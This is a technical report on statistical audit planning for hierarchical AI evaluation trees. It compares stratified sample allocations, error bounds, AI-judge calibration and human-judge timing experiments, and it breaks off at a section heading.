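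The cost-adjusted Neyman plan, scaled down to 60 root audits, would prove the same bound in about 53 hours. The two rules agree here only because S/√c happens to be almost the same at every level. With the union bound, where the weights are the numbers of nodes, the joint rule gives about 13,400 audits, as many as drawing nodes at random from the whole batch. Random sampling was therefore already the clean-sample plan that takes the least expert time for that bound.

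### The same rule in nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. IAEA (1982), a technical manual from the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how to plan inspections to detect the removal of a given amount of nuclear material, possibly from several groups of containers. The sample size for each group is roughly proportional to the total material the group holds. In one example, the goal is to detect the loss of 1,500 kg of uranium with 95% probability. A group of 12,000 items of 20 kg needs 470 checks, and a group of 47,760 items of 5 kg needs 475.

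The manual then considers a thief who spreads the theft over several groups. If the thief takes 400 kg from the first group, 1,000 kg from the second and 100 kg from a third, the chances of escaping notice are 45%, 14% and 81% respectively. The chance of escaping notice in all three is the product, 4.9%, just under the planned 5%. The manual also treats the inspection as a game against a thief who picks the most favourable split, and gets nearly the same sample sizes. It concludes that the cost of inspection "plays no role" once the goal and the risk are fixed.

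The evaluator doesn't know which levels of the tree contain errors, so the guarantee has to cover the worst case, even if nobody hid the errors on purpose. Reliability engineers reached a special case of the rule for systems that fail if any one component fails, where every component has a weight of 1. *On the design of component test plans based on system reliability* (1991) reports that testing equal numbers of each component minimises the total cost.

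### The price of a clean sample

The joint plan takes little expert time but rejects most systems that should pass. The system in the running example has a weighted error of 2.44%, less than half the tolerated 5%, but all 102 audits come out clean only 23% of the time. The 60 root audits alone are clean only 30% of the time. Under the 171-hour plan with separate bounds, the same system would pass about 0.4% of the time, because the larger samples offer more chances to find an error.

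An evaluator can calculate these chances before starting, as *Available Guardrails* (2026) points out for AI systems that answer only some questions. For a clean-sample plan, the chance is again close to δ^(true error/*t*).

Allowing some errors is simple when n is k times W at every level. Each error then adds the same amount, W/n, to the weighted estimate, so only the total number of errors matters. The expected number of errors in the sample is k times the weighted error, however the errors divide among the levels. For small counts, the Poisson distribution with that mean gives a safe limit on the chance of passing. A system at the tolerated rate *t* has at most a 5% chance of passing if the expected number is 3.00 when no errors are allowed, 4.74 when one is allowed, and 6.30 when two are allowed. Dividing these expected numbers by *t* gives k.

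| Errors allowed | Leaves | Height 1 | Height 2 | Roots | Hours | Chance that the example system passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 60 | 51.5 | 23% |
| 1 | 19 | 19 | 29 | 95 | 82 | 32% |
| 2 | 26 | 26 | 38 | 126 | 108 | 40% |
| 5 | 43 | 43 | 64 | 211 | 181 | 59% |
| 16 | 98 | 98 | 146 | 487 | 418 | 91% |

The evaluator has to choose the row before the audit begins, as with any acceptance number. The last row takes eight times as long as the first and makes sense only if the evaluator expects the true error to be near half of *t*. If the true weighted error were 0.5%, the first plan would pass about 74% of the time and the third about 97%.

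### Exact bounds when the sample contains errors

If n is not proportional to W, an error at one level counts for more than an error at another, so the total number of errors no longer determines the bound. This is true of the 429-audit sample, which has 0, 1, 1 and 5 errors from leaf to root. Statisticians have a general method for such cases, which goes back to a 1957 paper by Buehler on the reliability of systems with several parts.

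1. Before the audit, the evaluator chooses a rule that ranks all possible samples from best to worst, usually by their weighted estimates.
2. The evaluator takes a candidate value for the weighted error, such as 5%, and considers every combination of level error rates that adds up to it.
3. For each combination, the evaluator calculates the probability of a sample at least as good as the one observed, and keeps the highest of these probabilities.
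4. If even the highest probability is no more than δ, the candidate value is ruled out. The upper bound is the largest value that remains.

*Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) shows how much a joint bound can gain over separate bounds. In one example, a system works only if both of its parts work, and the parts have passed six out of six and eight out of eight tests. At 90% confidence, multiplying separate limits for the two parts gives a lower limit of 41.7% on the system's reliability, while the joint limit is 68.1%. The joint limit equals the limit that six clean tests of a single part would give, because in the worst case all the unreliability is in the part with fewer tests. If the parts instead pass four out of six and seven out of eight tests, multiplying separate limits gives 14.4% and the joint limit is 31.5%.

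The gain arises because the evaluator cares only about the total error. *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (2018) explains this for election audits that sample two groups of ballots separately. The total error can be small enough to confirm the winner even when the error in one group exceeds that group's share of the margin, so testing each group against its own share is wasteful. *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (2018) gives a procedure that searches for the division of error between the groups that is hardest to rule out. Similarly, *Exact and Conservative Inference for the Average Treatment Effect in Stratified Experiments* (Li, Spertus and Stark, 2025) compared three valid methods for medical trials and found that the one that searches for the worst case gave the sharpest results in its simulations, though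 it needed the most computing.

#### Finding the worst combination

*Inference about binary populations from stratified samples*, a chapter of online teaching notes, calculates that 300 errors can be distributed among ten strata of 400 items each in about 6 × 10¹⁶ ways. Under the usual rule, which ranks by the weighted estimate, checking every combination to find the worst case becomes infeasible beyond about three strata. The notes therefore develop a faster test, which calculates a probability for each stratum separately and combines them with Fisher's method, by adding their logarithms. A simple algorithm then finds the worst case by adding one error at a time to the stratum where it raises the combined probability most.

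Fisher's method is fast, but it needs a much larger sample when the audits find no errors. With four levels, the sample must be large enough that 7.75 errors would be expected at the tolerated rate, instead of 3.00, so a clean-sample proof in the running example would take about 133 hours. According to the notes, the method can be sharper than the older one when the strata are very different.

A search that stops too early may miss the worst combination and report a bound that is too optimistic. In Li's two-part example, a search that settled on 85% reliability for each part would report a limit of 72.3% instead of 68.1%. If the true reliabilities were 80% and 90%, that procedure would be right at most 88.7% of the time instead of the claimed 90%. Li's algorithm avoids this by dividing the possible combinations into regions and discarding a region only after showing that the worst case cannot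 lie inside it, so it can stop at any point and still report a safe limit. Li tested it on problems with one or two parts and names the number of parts as the main remaining obstacle, so a tree with four levels may be harder.

A short formula is often good enough. Bounding the error is mathematically the same problem as bounding an age-adjusted death rate, which is also a weighted sum of small counts. *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals* (Talih, Anderson and Parker, 2022) describes a method by Fay and Feuer. The evaluator calculates the estimate Σ Wₕkₕ/nₕ, where kₕ is the number of errors, and the variance Σ (Wₕ/nₕ)²kₕ, then adds the largest Wₕ/nₕ to the estimate and the square of that ratio to the variance. The upper bound is the 95th percentile of the gamma distribution with the resulting mean and variance.

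For the 429-audit sample, this gives the 5.4% quoted at the start. When there are no errors, the formula reduces exactly to the joint bound, ln(1/δ) times the largest W/n. Nobody has proved that the method always achieves its stated confidence, but it did in every simulation that Talih and colleagues ran. Three newer variants often gave tighter bounds, but their actual confidence sometimes fell below 95%.

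### Wrong weights, missed errors and bad splits

The joint plan has very little slack, so it is sensitive to wrong weights. If τ were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the leaf weight would be 5.4, and 12 clean leaf audits would prove nothing. Planning for a τ of 0.3 would require about 324, 108, 54 and 60 audits, which take 91 hours. The extra 39 hours are worth spending if τ is uncertain. But the higher weights also raise the example system's weighted error to 4.9%, so it would pass only about 5% of the time.

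The plan also assumes that the expert notices every error. If the expert notices only a share q of the errors at a level, the sample there has to be 1/q times as large. An expert who misses one root error in five needs 75 root audits instead of 60, which adds about 11 hours.

Nuclear inspectors have to allow for this too, because small losses are hard to measure. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, analyzed a hypothetical but realistic uranium plant with three groups of containers. In the worst case, about 80% of the goal amount came from the enriched uranium and the rest from the depleted uranium, and the inspection had only an 11.2% chance of detecting the loss. They searched a grid of possible splits and warn that a coarse grid always overestimates the detection probability.

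The same calculation can include failures in how a tree divides its task. Their share, s, has a weight of 1 in the weighted error, so the joint rule requires 60 clean checks of the split, as it does for the roots. If a reviewer can check a split in 30 minutes, an illustrative figure, this adds 30 hours and brings the whole proof to about 82 hours. If checking a split properly means reading the whole document, the 60 checks take 780 hours, which saves no time over whole-tree audits.

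### The stratified Hoeffding condition

Hoeffding's inequality also gives a bound for stratified samples, without any search or any assumption about error rates. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* derives it for AI answers grouped by the model's confidence. One audit at a level can move the weighted estimate by at most Wₕ/nₕ, and the inequality turns these limits into a condition on the sample. In its one-sided form, the true weighted error exceeds the estimate by ε or more with probability at most δ if

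Σ Wₕ²/nₕ ≤ 2ε²/ln(1/δ).

The version in the paper covers errors in both directions and has ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). If audits cost the same at every level, the smallest sample that meets the condition has n proportional to W. If costs differ, the cheapest sample has n proportional to W/√c. This allocation doesn't depend on the error rates, so the evaluator doesn't need a pilot to estimate them.

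Like Hoeffding's bound for a single error rate, the condition is safe but very loose when errors are rare. In the running example, a clean sample leaves ε = 5%, and the condition requires at least 1,732 audits, 17 times as many as the joint bound. The fastest division takes about 766 hours, practically as long as 59 whole-tree audits, so an evaluator would gain nothing from having a tree and good influence weights.

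A bound that uses the observed variance can require fewer audits. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) compares Hoeffding's inequality with one such bound, the empirical Bernstein inequality. To show that a single error rate is at most 5% from a sample with no errors, its formulas require 738 audits under Hoeffding and 174 under Bernstein. The exact binomial method needs 59. The Bernstein bound includes a term that shrinks with n but does not depend on the variance, so at moderate sample sizes it can be looser than Hoeffding's when errors are common.

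### Which rule for which goal

In the table, m is the expected number of errors from the Poisson calculation. At 95% confidence, m is 3.00 if the plan allows no errors, 4.74 if it allows one and 6.30 if it allows two.

| Goal | Rule for the audits at each level | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the weighted error as precisely as possible | n proportional to WS/√c | Weights, costs, a rough guess of each level's error rate |
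| Prove a bound for each level separately, then add them | n proportional to √(W/c) | Weights, costs, *t*, δ |
| Prove one joint bound from a clean sample | n = W × ln(1/δ)/t | Weights, *t*, δ |
| Prove one joint bound and give good systems a better chance | n = W × m/t | Weights, *t*, δ, a guess of the true weighted error to choose how many errors to allow |
| Prove a bound without any assumption about how rare errors are | n proportional to W/√c, or to W if costs are equal | Weights, costs, *t*, δ, the expected gap between the estimate and *t* |
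| Bound the error from a stratified sample that contains errors | Worst combination of level error rates, or the Fay–Feuer formula | Weights, δ, audits and errors at each level; for the worst-case search, a ranking rule chosen in advance |

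## Simulated audits on fully labelled AI outputs

The allocation rules make assumptions about AI errors that a real audit cannot test, because the true error rate is unknown when the audit ends. Researchers can test these assumptions by simulating audits on outputs that people have already labelled. They hide the labels, reveal only those the audit plan selects, and compare the estimated error rate with the true rate in the whole set. Then they repeat the audit with new random draws, usually thousands of times.

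The typical gap between the estimated and true rates shows how precise the plan is. The share of repetitions in which a 95% interval misses the true rate shows whether its coverage is actually 95%.

The estimates in these experiments are accurate mainly because the audited answers are chosen at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives a formula for the range of accuracy that the revealed labels allow without random selection. Suppose an expert checks 200 of 8,000 answers and finds 161 right. The other 7,800 could all be wrong or all be right, so the share of right answers among all 8,000 could be anywhere from 2% to 99.5%. If the expert drew the 200 at random, the share of right answers in the sample is usually within a few percentage points of the overall share.

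### Strata from the model's own confidence

The same study simulated audits of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The model answered each question and gave a probability from 1 to 100 that its answer was right. It answered 80.54% of the questions correctly. The researchers sorted the answers into at most five bands of confidence, merging any band with fewer than 25 answers into a neighbouring one, and ran each audit plan 5,000 times.

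| How the plan divides 200 labels | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each band | 4.56 |
| In proportion to the size of the band | 2.46 |
| Ideal Neyman allocation | 2.41 |
| No bands, simple random sample (calculated) | 2.8 |

Equal allocation was worse than ignoring confidence, and it would need about 3.4 times as many labels to match the proportional plan. This happened because most answers fell into a few large bands. If one of five bands holds 90% of the answers, equal allocation puts 160 of the 200 labels in the bands that hold the remaining 10%. In the running example, equal allocation took only 19% more expert time than the best plan, because the levels' influence weights are less uneven than the band sizes here.

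The ideal Neyman plan uses the true standard deviation in each band, which can be computed only from the hidden labels. Even so, it would need only about 4% fewer labels than the proportional plan.

The bands helped even though models' stated confidence was often far from their accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images, all eight models were overconfident on average, one by 59.6 points. Overconfidence does not bias the estimate, because the evaluator uses confidence only to form groups. The bands still help if, for example, answers given with 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time, as long as answers given with 50% confidence are right less often than that.

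The replays also tested the Hoeffding condition. Under every fixed plan, errors of five points or more were rarer than the inequality allows, but the bound is loose. For 200 labels divided in proportion, it limits the chance of such an error to 74%, while a typical error of 2.46 points implies a chance of about 4%.

### Strata from an AI judge's scores

An evaluator can also stratify outputs by the scores of a separate AI judge. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* simulated audits on three datasets of human preferences between AI answers, each with 648 to 2,870 pairs, and on 19 question-answering systems. For each system, people had judged whether the cited evidence supported its answers to 1,000 questions. Most of the audit plans could reveal a quarter of the human labels.

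The study compares plans by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the estimate and the true value. A plan with a 10% lower mean squared error needs roughly 10% fewer labels for the same precision.

The reference plan sorts the outputs into ten bins by score, samples each bin in proportion to its size and takes the weighted average of the human labels. Sampling without the bins gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher on the preference data, and almost three times as high for one of the question-answering systems. Shuffling the scores among the outputs removed the bins' advantage, so that advantage came from the information in the scores.

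The scores can also correct the estimate after sampling. If the sampled outputs in a bin have higher AI scores than the bin as a whole, the evaluator lowers the bin's human average slightly. This correction comes from prediction-powered inference, which combines many AI predictions with a few human labels. Fisch and colleagues extended it to stratified sampling in 2024, and much of the later work on using AI scores to divide human labels starts from their method, stratified prediction-powered inference.

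With ten bins, the plan already used most of what the scores could contribute. The best possible linear correction, which requires knowing all the labels, lowered the mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%. A correction fitted to the revealed labels performed between 2.5% better and 0.5% worse than no correction.

With 100 labels on one preference collection, five bins in each of four task groups gave a more precise estimate than ten. Ten bins per group made 40 strata, and 30 of them received only two labels.

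#### Approximate Neyman allocation

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found larger gains from unequal allocation. They had a smaller, cheaper model answer every question ten times and measured how much its answers disagreed. They put the questions on which all ten answers agreed in one stratum and divided the rest into four equal groups by the amount of disagreement. They then approximated S for each stratum, using the share of answers that agreed with the most common one in place of the larger model's accuracy.

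On four benchmarks, with 3,000 repetitions per plan, the method reached the precision of simple random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels, or 22.9% fewer on average. In the case with the largest saving, 144 labels did the work of 200. A closer test on one benchmark compared ways of dividing the labels among the same five strata:

| Allocation | Mean squared error, relative to simple random sampling |
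|---|---|
| Equal | 90.9% |
| In proportion to stratum size | 91.4% |
| Approximate Neyman | 83.7% |
| Ideal Neyman | 82.8% |

Differences of a few points in this table are within the noise. At 100 labels the approximate rule appeared to beat the ideal one, 80.7% to 85.7%, which must be mostly chance.

The approximate rule is also closer to proportional allocation than its name suggests. Liu and colleagues add 0.75 to every S before dividing the labels. Since S cannot exceed 0.5 for right-or-wrong outcomes, no stratum can get more than 1.67 times as many labels per question as another. Moderately lowering or raising the added amount hardly changed the results, but a much larger amount, which brings the plan close to proportional allocation, made them worse.

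The studies agree fairly well on how much unequal allocation could help. Compared with proportional allocation over the same strata, ideal unequal allocation would have lowered the mean squared error by about 4% for GPT-5.5, 9% in the test by Liu and colleagues and 11% on one of the preference collections. An evaluator who doesn't know the true S gets only part of this reduction.

### How confident scores misdirect an audit

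Gains and losses were much larger for some of the 19 question-answering systems. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* tested the rule that predicts each bin's S from the judge's scores instead of a pilot. The rule lowered the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, and its effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

In the best case, people had either accepted all or rejected all of the answers in each of the lowest-scoring bins, so the true S there was zero and the rule correctly moved labels elsewhere. In the worst case, the judge scored the answers in the top bin at almost 1, but people accepted only 77% of them. The rule relied on those scores and cut the bin's labels from 25 to five, and the bin's contribution to the variance rose more than sixfold.

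The researchers then changed the judge's confidence. Making its probabilities more extreme, so that 80% became about 94%, raised the mean squared error in 26 of 27 set-ups. Making them milder, so that 80% became about 67%, lowered it in 20 of the 27. The milder probabilities mostly moved the plan back towards proportional allocation, which protects against a judge that is confidently wrong.

This problem is even worse when each output gets its own audit probability and the results are weighted to match. If the AI is sure of a wrong answer, the error is unlikely to be selected but gets a huge weight when it is. Liu and colleagues tried two versions of this method on four benchmarks, and neither beat simple random sampling.

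A newer method of this kind, which hedges against wrong uncertainty estimates, beat its uniform-sampling control for 18 of the 19 question-answering systems. It beat proportional sampling within ten score bins for only four of the 19. The method limits only the expected number of labels, and it used more than the planned 250 in about 48% of the runs.

Better estimates of each system did not always help to choose the best one. With 250 labels per system, proportional sampling picked the true best of the 19 systems in 99.1% of repetitions and the score-based rule in 97.2%. With 100 labels, the rates were 89.9% and 85.8%. Choosing the best system depends on the differences between estimates, and the errors in two estimates cancel less when their samples overlap less.

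#### Finding errors and estimating their rate

Auditing the least confident outputs first can still be a good way to find and repair errors. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) planted a single wrong tool call in each run of an AI agent and allowed one check per run. It used a second model's probabilities to score confidence in each call. Checking the least confident call repaired the error in 92% of runs on one test set and 65% on another, compared with 42% and 40% for a randomly chosen call. In a different environment, the confidence scores were no better than chance.

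Auditing the least confident tenth of the outputs finds more errors, on average, than a random audit of the same size if that tenth contains more than a tenth of the errors. If the AI makes most of its mistakes confidently, the share can fall below a tenth, and the random audit then finds more. Even when auditing the least confident outputs finds more errors, it does not measure the error rate, because nobody checks the confident outputs.

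### Pilot samples

A pilot could show where people disagree with the judge before the evaluator uses most of the labels. In the replays of the 19 question-answering systems, the researchers used a fifth of the 250 labels for a pilot, about five in each of ten bins, and divided the rest based on the results.

This learned plan did worse than the rule based on scores alone for all 19 systems when both pooled their pilot and later labels. Five labels give little information about a bin's S. The average of the two plans did better than the score-based rule for 17 of the 19 systems, and its mean squared error was about 7% lower in the median case. On the preference data, the average did better in only one of eight set-ups, so the benefit did not carry over to a different kind of judgement.

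The result also depended on how the researchers combined the pilot with the later labels. The unbiased formula, which lets each pilot item represent only itself, raised the mean squared error by about 19% even when the final division of labels was exactly proportional. With learned quotas, this formula did not beat a plain proportional sample for any of the 19 systems. Pooling all the labels beat the proportional sample for 14 systems but biased the estimate by up to 1.83 percentage points. A bias that large would be hard to accept in an audit meant to show that at most 5% of verdicts are wrong.

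An evaluator with labels from an earlier, similar evaluation can use a replay to choose among plans without collecting new labels. Without such labels, the study recommends proportional sampling within five to ten score bins and no pilot. This also suits the levels of an evaluation tree, where each pilot label at the root takes 45 minutes.

### Intervals that miss the truth too often

A precise estimate can have an unreliable confidence interval. In the replays, the researchers computed ordinary 95% intervals (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate.

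| Plan for the 19 question-answering systems | Share of 95% intervals that contained the truth |
|---|---|
| Quotas from scores alone, labels pooled | 93.8% to 95.1% |
| Average of learned and score-based quotas, labels pooled | 88.1% to 93.5% |
| Learned quotas, labels pooled | 75.2% to 91.2% |
| Learned quotas, unbiased fixed weights | 85.0% to 93.0% |

The intervals from the mixture that performed best for 17 of 19 systems therefore missed the true value up to 12% of the time instead of 5%. Bias caused part of the failure in the pooled plans. The plan with unbiased weights also failed, even though its estimates and estimated variances were both right on average. When the researchers replaced only its estimated variance with the true one, the intervals contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time.

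The estimated variance was too low in most repetitions and far too high in a few. Its median was 55% to 75% of the true value. As with small pilots, the cause is that most small samples from a bin with few errors contain none.

The defect is worse at the error rates that matter for safety. In the running example, if 2% of the answers are wrong, 60 random root audits find no errors about 30% of the time. The ordinary interval then runs from 0% to 0% and misses the true rate, so its overall coverage is only about 70%. The exact binomial bound avoids this, giving 4.9% when the audits find no errors.

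### Using human labels to calibrate an AI judge

An evaluator can also use human labels to measure how often an AI judge is wrong, then let the judge mark every answer. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones and 78% of all answers. The share of right answers must then be (0.78 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 80%. The evaluator estimates the 90% and the 30% from the human labels, and any error in these estimates grows when the evaluator divides by the gap between them.

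*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* had each of eight models judge the answers of the other seven, which gave 56 pairs. Only six pairs on MMLU-Pro, and none on MMMU-Pro, needed fewer human labels with the judge than with direct random audits.

An accurate judge did not always reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 84% of its judgements of GPT-5.5, but calibrating it would take four times as many human labels as auditing GPT-5.5 directly. A judge that accepted every answer would be right about 80% of the time on the same task, but its judgements would provide no information. The largest reduction, about 31%, came from using GPT-5.5 to judge Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model.

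Even these figures favour the judge, because they omit the labels needed to find wrong answers for calibration. In the running example, 2% of roots have a local error, so an expert would have to check about 1,500 roots to find 30 wrong ones, which takes 1,125 hours.

Rare errors hurt calibration in another way too. By the study's formula, using a judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones saves about a third of the labels when half the answers are wrong. When only 2% are wrong, it takes about four and a half times as many labels as direct auditing. The judge then rejects far more right answers than wrong ones, so even a small mistake in its estimated false-alarm rate is large compared with the error rate being measured.

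*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) makes better use of the same labels by treating each one as both direct evidence about the error rate and evidence about the judge. The method also keeps the judge's estimated error rates within limits that the labels make plausible. A version that stratifies by judge confidence had a mean squared error up to roughly 30% lower than the strongest alternative tested, with the largest gains when there were few human labels.

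The limits can bias the estimate, because Shen and colleagues set them from 75% intervals and the judge's true error rates will sometimes lie outside them. Accepting that risk is reasonable when comparing models during development, but less so in an audit that has to support a stated confidence.

#### Choosing how often to pay for the better rater

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how often to use an expensive rater alongside a cheap one. The cheap rater marks every output. The expensive rater marks a random share of them, and the evaluator adds the average difference between the two as a correction. The best share is

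√[(cost of cheap rating / cost of expensive rating) × D / (V − D)],

where V is the variance of the expensive ratings and D is the average squared difference between the two raters. If D is close to V or above it, the cheap rater is no help and the evaluator should use only the expensive one.

For verdicts that are right or wrong, D is the share on which the raters disagree, and V is close to the error rate when errors are rare. A judge that answers only yes or no therefore has to be wrong less often than the system it is judging. If 2% of root answers are wrong, a judge that disagrees with the expert on 3% is useless. A judge that disagrees on 0.5% and costs a thousandth as much as the expert would cut the cost to about 28% of that of an expert-only audit, with experts checking 1.9% of the answers. An evaluator who doesn't yet know either error rate can't be sure whether the judge would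 help.

A policy that consulted the expensive rater more often on uncertain cases needed only about 40% of the usual budget to reach a typical error of 5 points in replays on Chatbot Arena, a collection of comparisons between chatbots. The expensive rater was an AI, Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose verdict was the majority of ten votes, and Angelopoulos and colleagues had trained the cheap rater to predict those votes. They took the policy's settings from comparisons of other chatbots, and the gains were smaller when they estimated the settings from 200 fully labelled examples instead. The method also helped when humans labelled a question-answering system's outputs, but choosing cases by uncertainty was little better than choosing them at random.

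### Rare errors and evaluation trees

All these experiments use flat lists of outputs, with no levels that feed into each other, so they do not test influence weights or the assumption that a tree without local errors gives the right verdict. In most of them, every label takes the same effort, whereas a root audit in the running example takes eleven times as long as a leaf audit.

Most of their error rates are also much higher than would be acceptable in a safety audit. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 19% of the MMLU-Pro questions and GPT-5.4 nano on 59%. At such rates, 200 labelled answers contain dozens of errors, and S hardly differs between strata.

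At low error rates, unequal allocation saves more than in most of the replays. Suppose an AI judge marks 1,000 of the 10,000 root answers as doubtful, and these contain half of the 200 wrong ones. The error rate is then 10% among the doubtful answers and about 1.1% among the others. Sampling the two groups in proportion to their size reduces the 204-hour plan for estimating the weighted error only to about 198 hours. Neyman allocation, which audits the doubtful answers more heavily, reduces it to about 167 hours. The doubtful answers then get almost a quarter of the root audits, although they are a tenth of the roots. However, unequal allocation exposes the audit to the confident mistakes seen in the replays.

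The same scores do not reduce the number of audits needed for a proof. The clean-sample plan needs 60 root audits for a *t* of 5%. Splitting the roots into doubtful and confident answers gives the two groups weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and the joint rule then requires 6 and 54 audits, which still total 60.

The replays also treat the answer key as an expert who is never wrong. Gibbs and colleagues assume the same in their work on selective auditing, where they also assume that all audits cost the same, and they list both assumptions as problems for future work. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives a correction for an expert with known error rates, and it shows how much a small expert error rate matters when most answers are right. If 2% of the root answers are wrong, and the expert misses a fifth of these and wrongly rejects 1% of the right ones, the audit will on average find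 an error rate of 2.6%. More than a third of the errors it counts will be the expert's own, and a larger sample will not reduce that share.

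## Experiments with human judges: audit time and reliability by level

Experiments with people can measure how long an audit takes and how often the auditor is wrong, which the replays on labelled data could not. However, the two main experiments studied people judging summaries and exam answers, not experts auditing an evaluation tree.

### Timings from the book-summary study

Wu and colleagues recorded in detail how long their labellers took. The 4 minutes for a leaf in the running example include about 2.5 minutes of reading and 1.5 minutes of comparing two summaries. The 13 hours for a whole book were almost all reading.

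Judgements higher in the tree were not much slower, and a labeller generally needed 10 to 15 minutes for a set of three comparisons at any height. The program limited each node's input to about 600 tokens (word fragments) at a leaf, 10 to 13 short summaries at height 1 and up to about eight summaries above that. An evaluator who limits every node's input in the same way could expect audit times to rise much less with height than in the running example, where an audit is assumed to take 4 minutes at a leaf and 45 at the root.

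Labellers spend much of their time at a leaf reading, so Wu and colleagues had them compare three summaries of the same passage in all three possible pairs. This cut the reading time per comparison to about 0.8 minutes and should have cut the total time per comparison from 4 minutes to 2.3. The measured total was 1.8 minutes, perhaps because the third comparison often follows from the first two.

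An auditor could save time in the same way if the tree asks several questions about one passage. Checking three answers would take 7 minutes if they share a passage and 12 minutes if they are on separate passages. Because of the design effect, grouping answers by passage is worthwhile only if the correlation between errors on the same passage is below about 0.36.

### Agreement between labellers

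Two labellers read each of the 40 books in the final test. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which model-written summary was better. If one summary in each pair really was better and the labellers' mistakes were independent, each labeller was right about 89% of the time. If they tended to make the same mistakes, each was right less often.

Agreement fell when labellers found the input summaries less coherent, and the inputs got worse further up the tree. Audits near the root, which have the greatest influence on the verdict, may therefore be the least reliable. Improving the lower levels would then both reduce errors and make the audits above them more accurate.

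### Sampling by depth

For the last phase of training, Wu and colleagues chose a random depth and then a random task at that depth. Only about a third of the training tasks were leaves, although leaves are the vast majority of nodes in a real tree. They suspected that this hurt the model, because their best model trained on full trees did worse on the lower levels than one trained only on the first part of each tree. But a later model did worse at every height, which makes this explanation less likely. They also listed a bug and noisy comparisons at the higher levels as possible causes.

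Choosing a depth at random and then a node at that depth divides the audits about equally across levels. This is much better than choosing nodes at random from the whole batch. In the running example, with τ at 0.1, equal allocation takes only 19% longer than the best plan. With τ at 0.3, more leaf errors reach the root, and equal allocation takes about 1,190 hours compared with 721 for the best plan. It is therefore a reasonable default only when few leaf errors reach the root.

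### Critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging a judgement is easier than making one. They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees and gave them five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. People first answered a question and wrote down their reasoning. A critic then read two such responses and gave an answer, and a second-order critic read the two responses and two critiques of them. On two of the sets, a third-order critic also read two second-order critiques.

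The table shows the results for an English exam. The last column gives the accuracy of a majority vote among judgements of the same kind that together took about as much effort as one third-order critique.

| Stage | Correct | Minutes per judgement | Majority vote, equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 49.1% | 18.4 | 57.0% |
| Critique | 58.1% | 17.0 | 63.3% |
| Second-order critique | 60.9% | 15.8 | 63.0% |
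| Third-order critique | 67.2% | 14.2 | 67.2% |

Judgements at each level took less time and were more often right than those at the level below. But a third-order critique depends on six earlier judgements, so the whole chain took almost two hours per question. The accuracy of a vote among ordinary critiques was within four percentage points of the third-order critique's, a difference of two or three questions out of 64. On high-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 93.8%, while the time per judgement stayed between 14 and 15.5 minutes.

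The pattern changed when people judged an AI's answers and its critiques of itself. Wen and colleagues tested two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on harder mathematics and English questions. Participants working alone were right 43.8% of the time in mathematics and 34.4% in English. First-order critics, who saw the AI's answers, did much better, and with the larger model they were right 68.8% and 67.2% of the time. The third order lowered accuracy in three of the four set-ups, by one to three questions out of 64, and raised it by five questions in the fourth. These changes are too small to show whether a third order helps or harms.

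At the third order, people's accuracy stayed within four points of that of the AI critiques they had just read, so they added little of their own. Wen and colleagues had also removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong, which excluded its most consistent mistakes, the ones an audit most needs to find.

Experts who audit without assistance can find errors only in tasks they can do themselves, and these participants got more than half of the harder questions wrong.

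### How audit time changes the plan

The experiments suggest two alternatives to the running example. In the first, which follows Wu and colleagues, an audit takes 4 minutes at every level. In the second, an audit takes 4 minutes at the leaves and gets shorter at higher levels, at the same rate as in the English exam. The second pattern is less likely to apply to an evaluation tree, because a node in a tree combines different answers, while Wen's critics re-judged the same question at every order. The table shows the plan adjusted for audit time, for a standard error of one percentage point and τ at 0.1.

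| Height | Running example: minutes | Audits | Same time at every level: minutes | Audits | Time falls with height: minutes | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaves) | 4 | 49 | 4 | 17 | 4.0 | 16 |
| 1 | 6 | 64 | 4 | 27 | 3.7 | 25 |
| 2 | 15 | 85 | 4 | 58 | 3.4 | 56 |
| 3 (root) | 45 | 231 | 4 | 270 | 3.1 | 276 |
| Total | | 429 | | 372 | | 373 |
| Hours | | 204 | | 25 | | 20 |

When root audits take less time, the plans put more of the sample at the roots but are otherwise similar. Proving a 5% bound with a clean sample takes 102 audits in every case, but the total time drops from 51.5 hours to 6.8 if every audit takes 4 minutes, and to 5.7 if audit time falls with height.

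Four minutes is probably too short for checking a root verdict, because deciding whether a conclusion follows from its inputs is harder than choosing the better of two summaries. If a careful audit took 12 minutes at every level, the estimate would take about 74 hours and the proof about 20 hours.

The experiments provide much less information about error variance. Labellers in the book study rated quality from 1 to 7, which doesn't give an error rate. In the English exam, the share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 33%, but the standard deviation S fell only from 0.50 to 0.47. Audits deal with much rarer errors, so an evaluator still has to assume S or estimate it from a pilot.

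### Experts who miss errors

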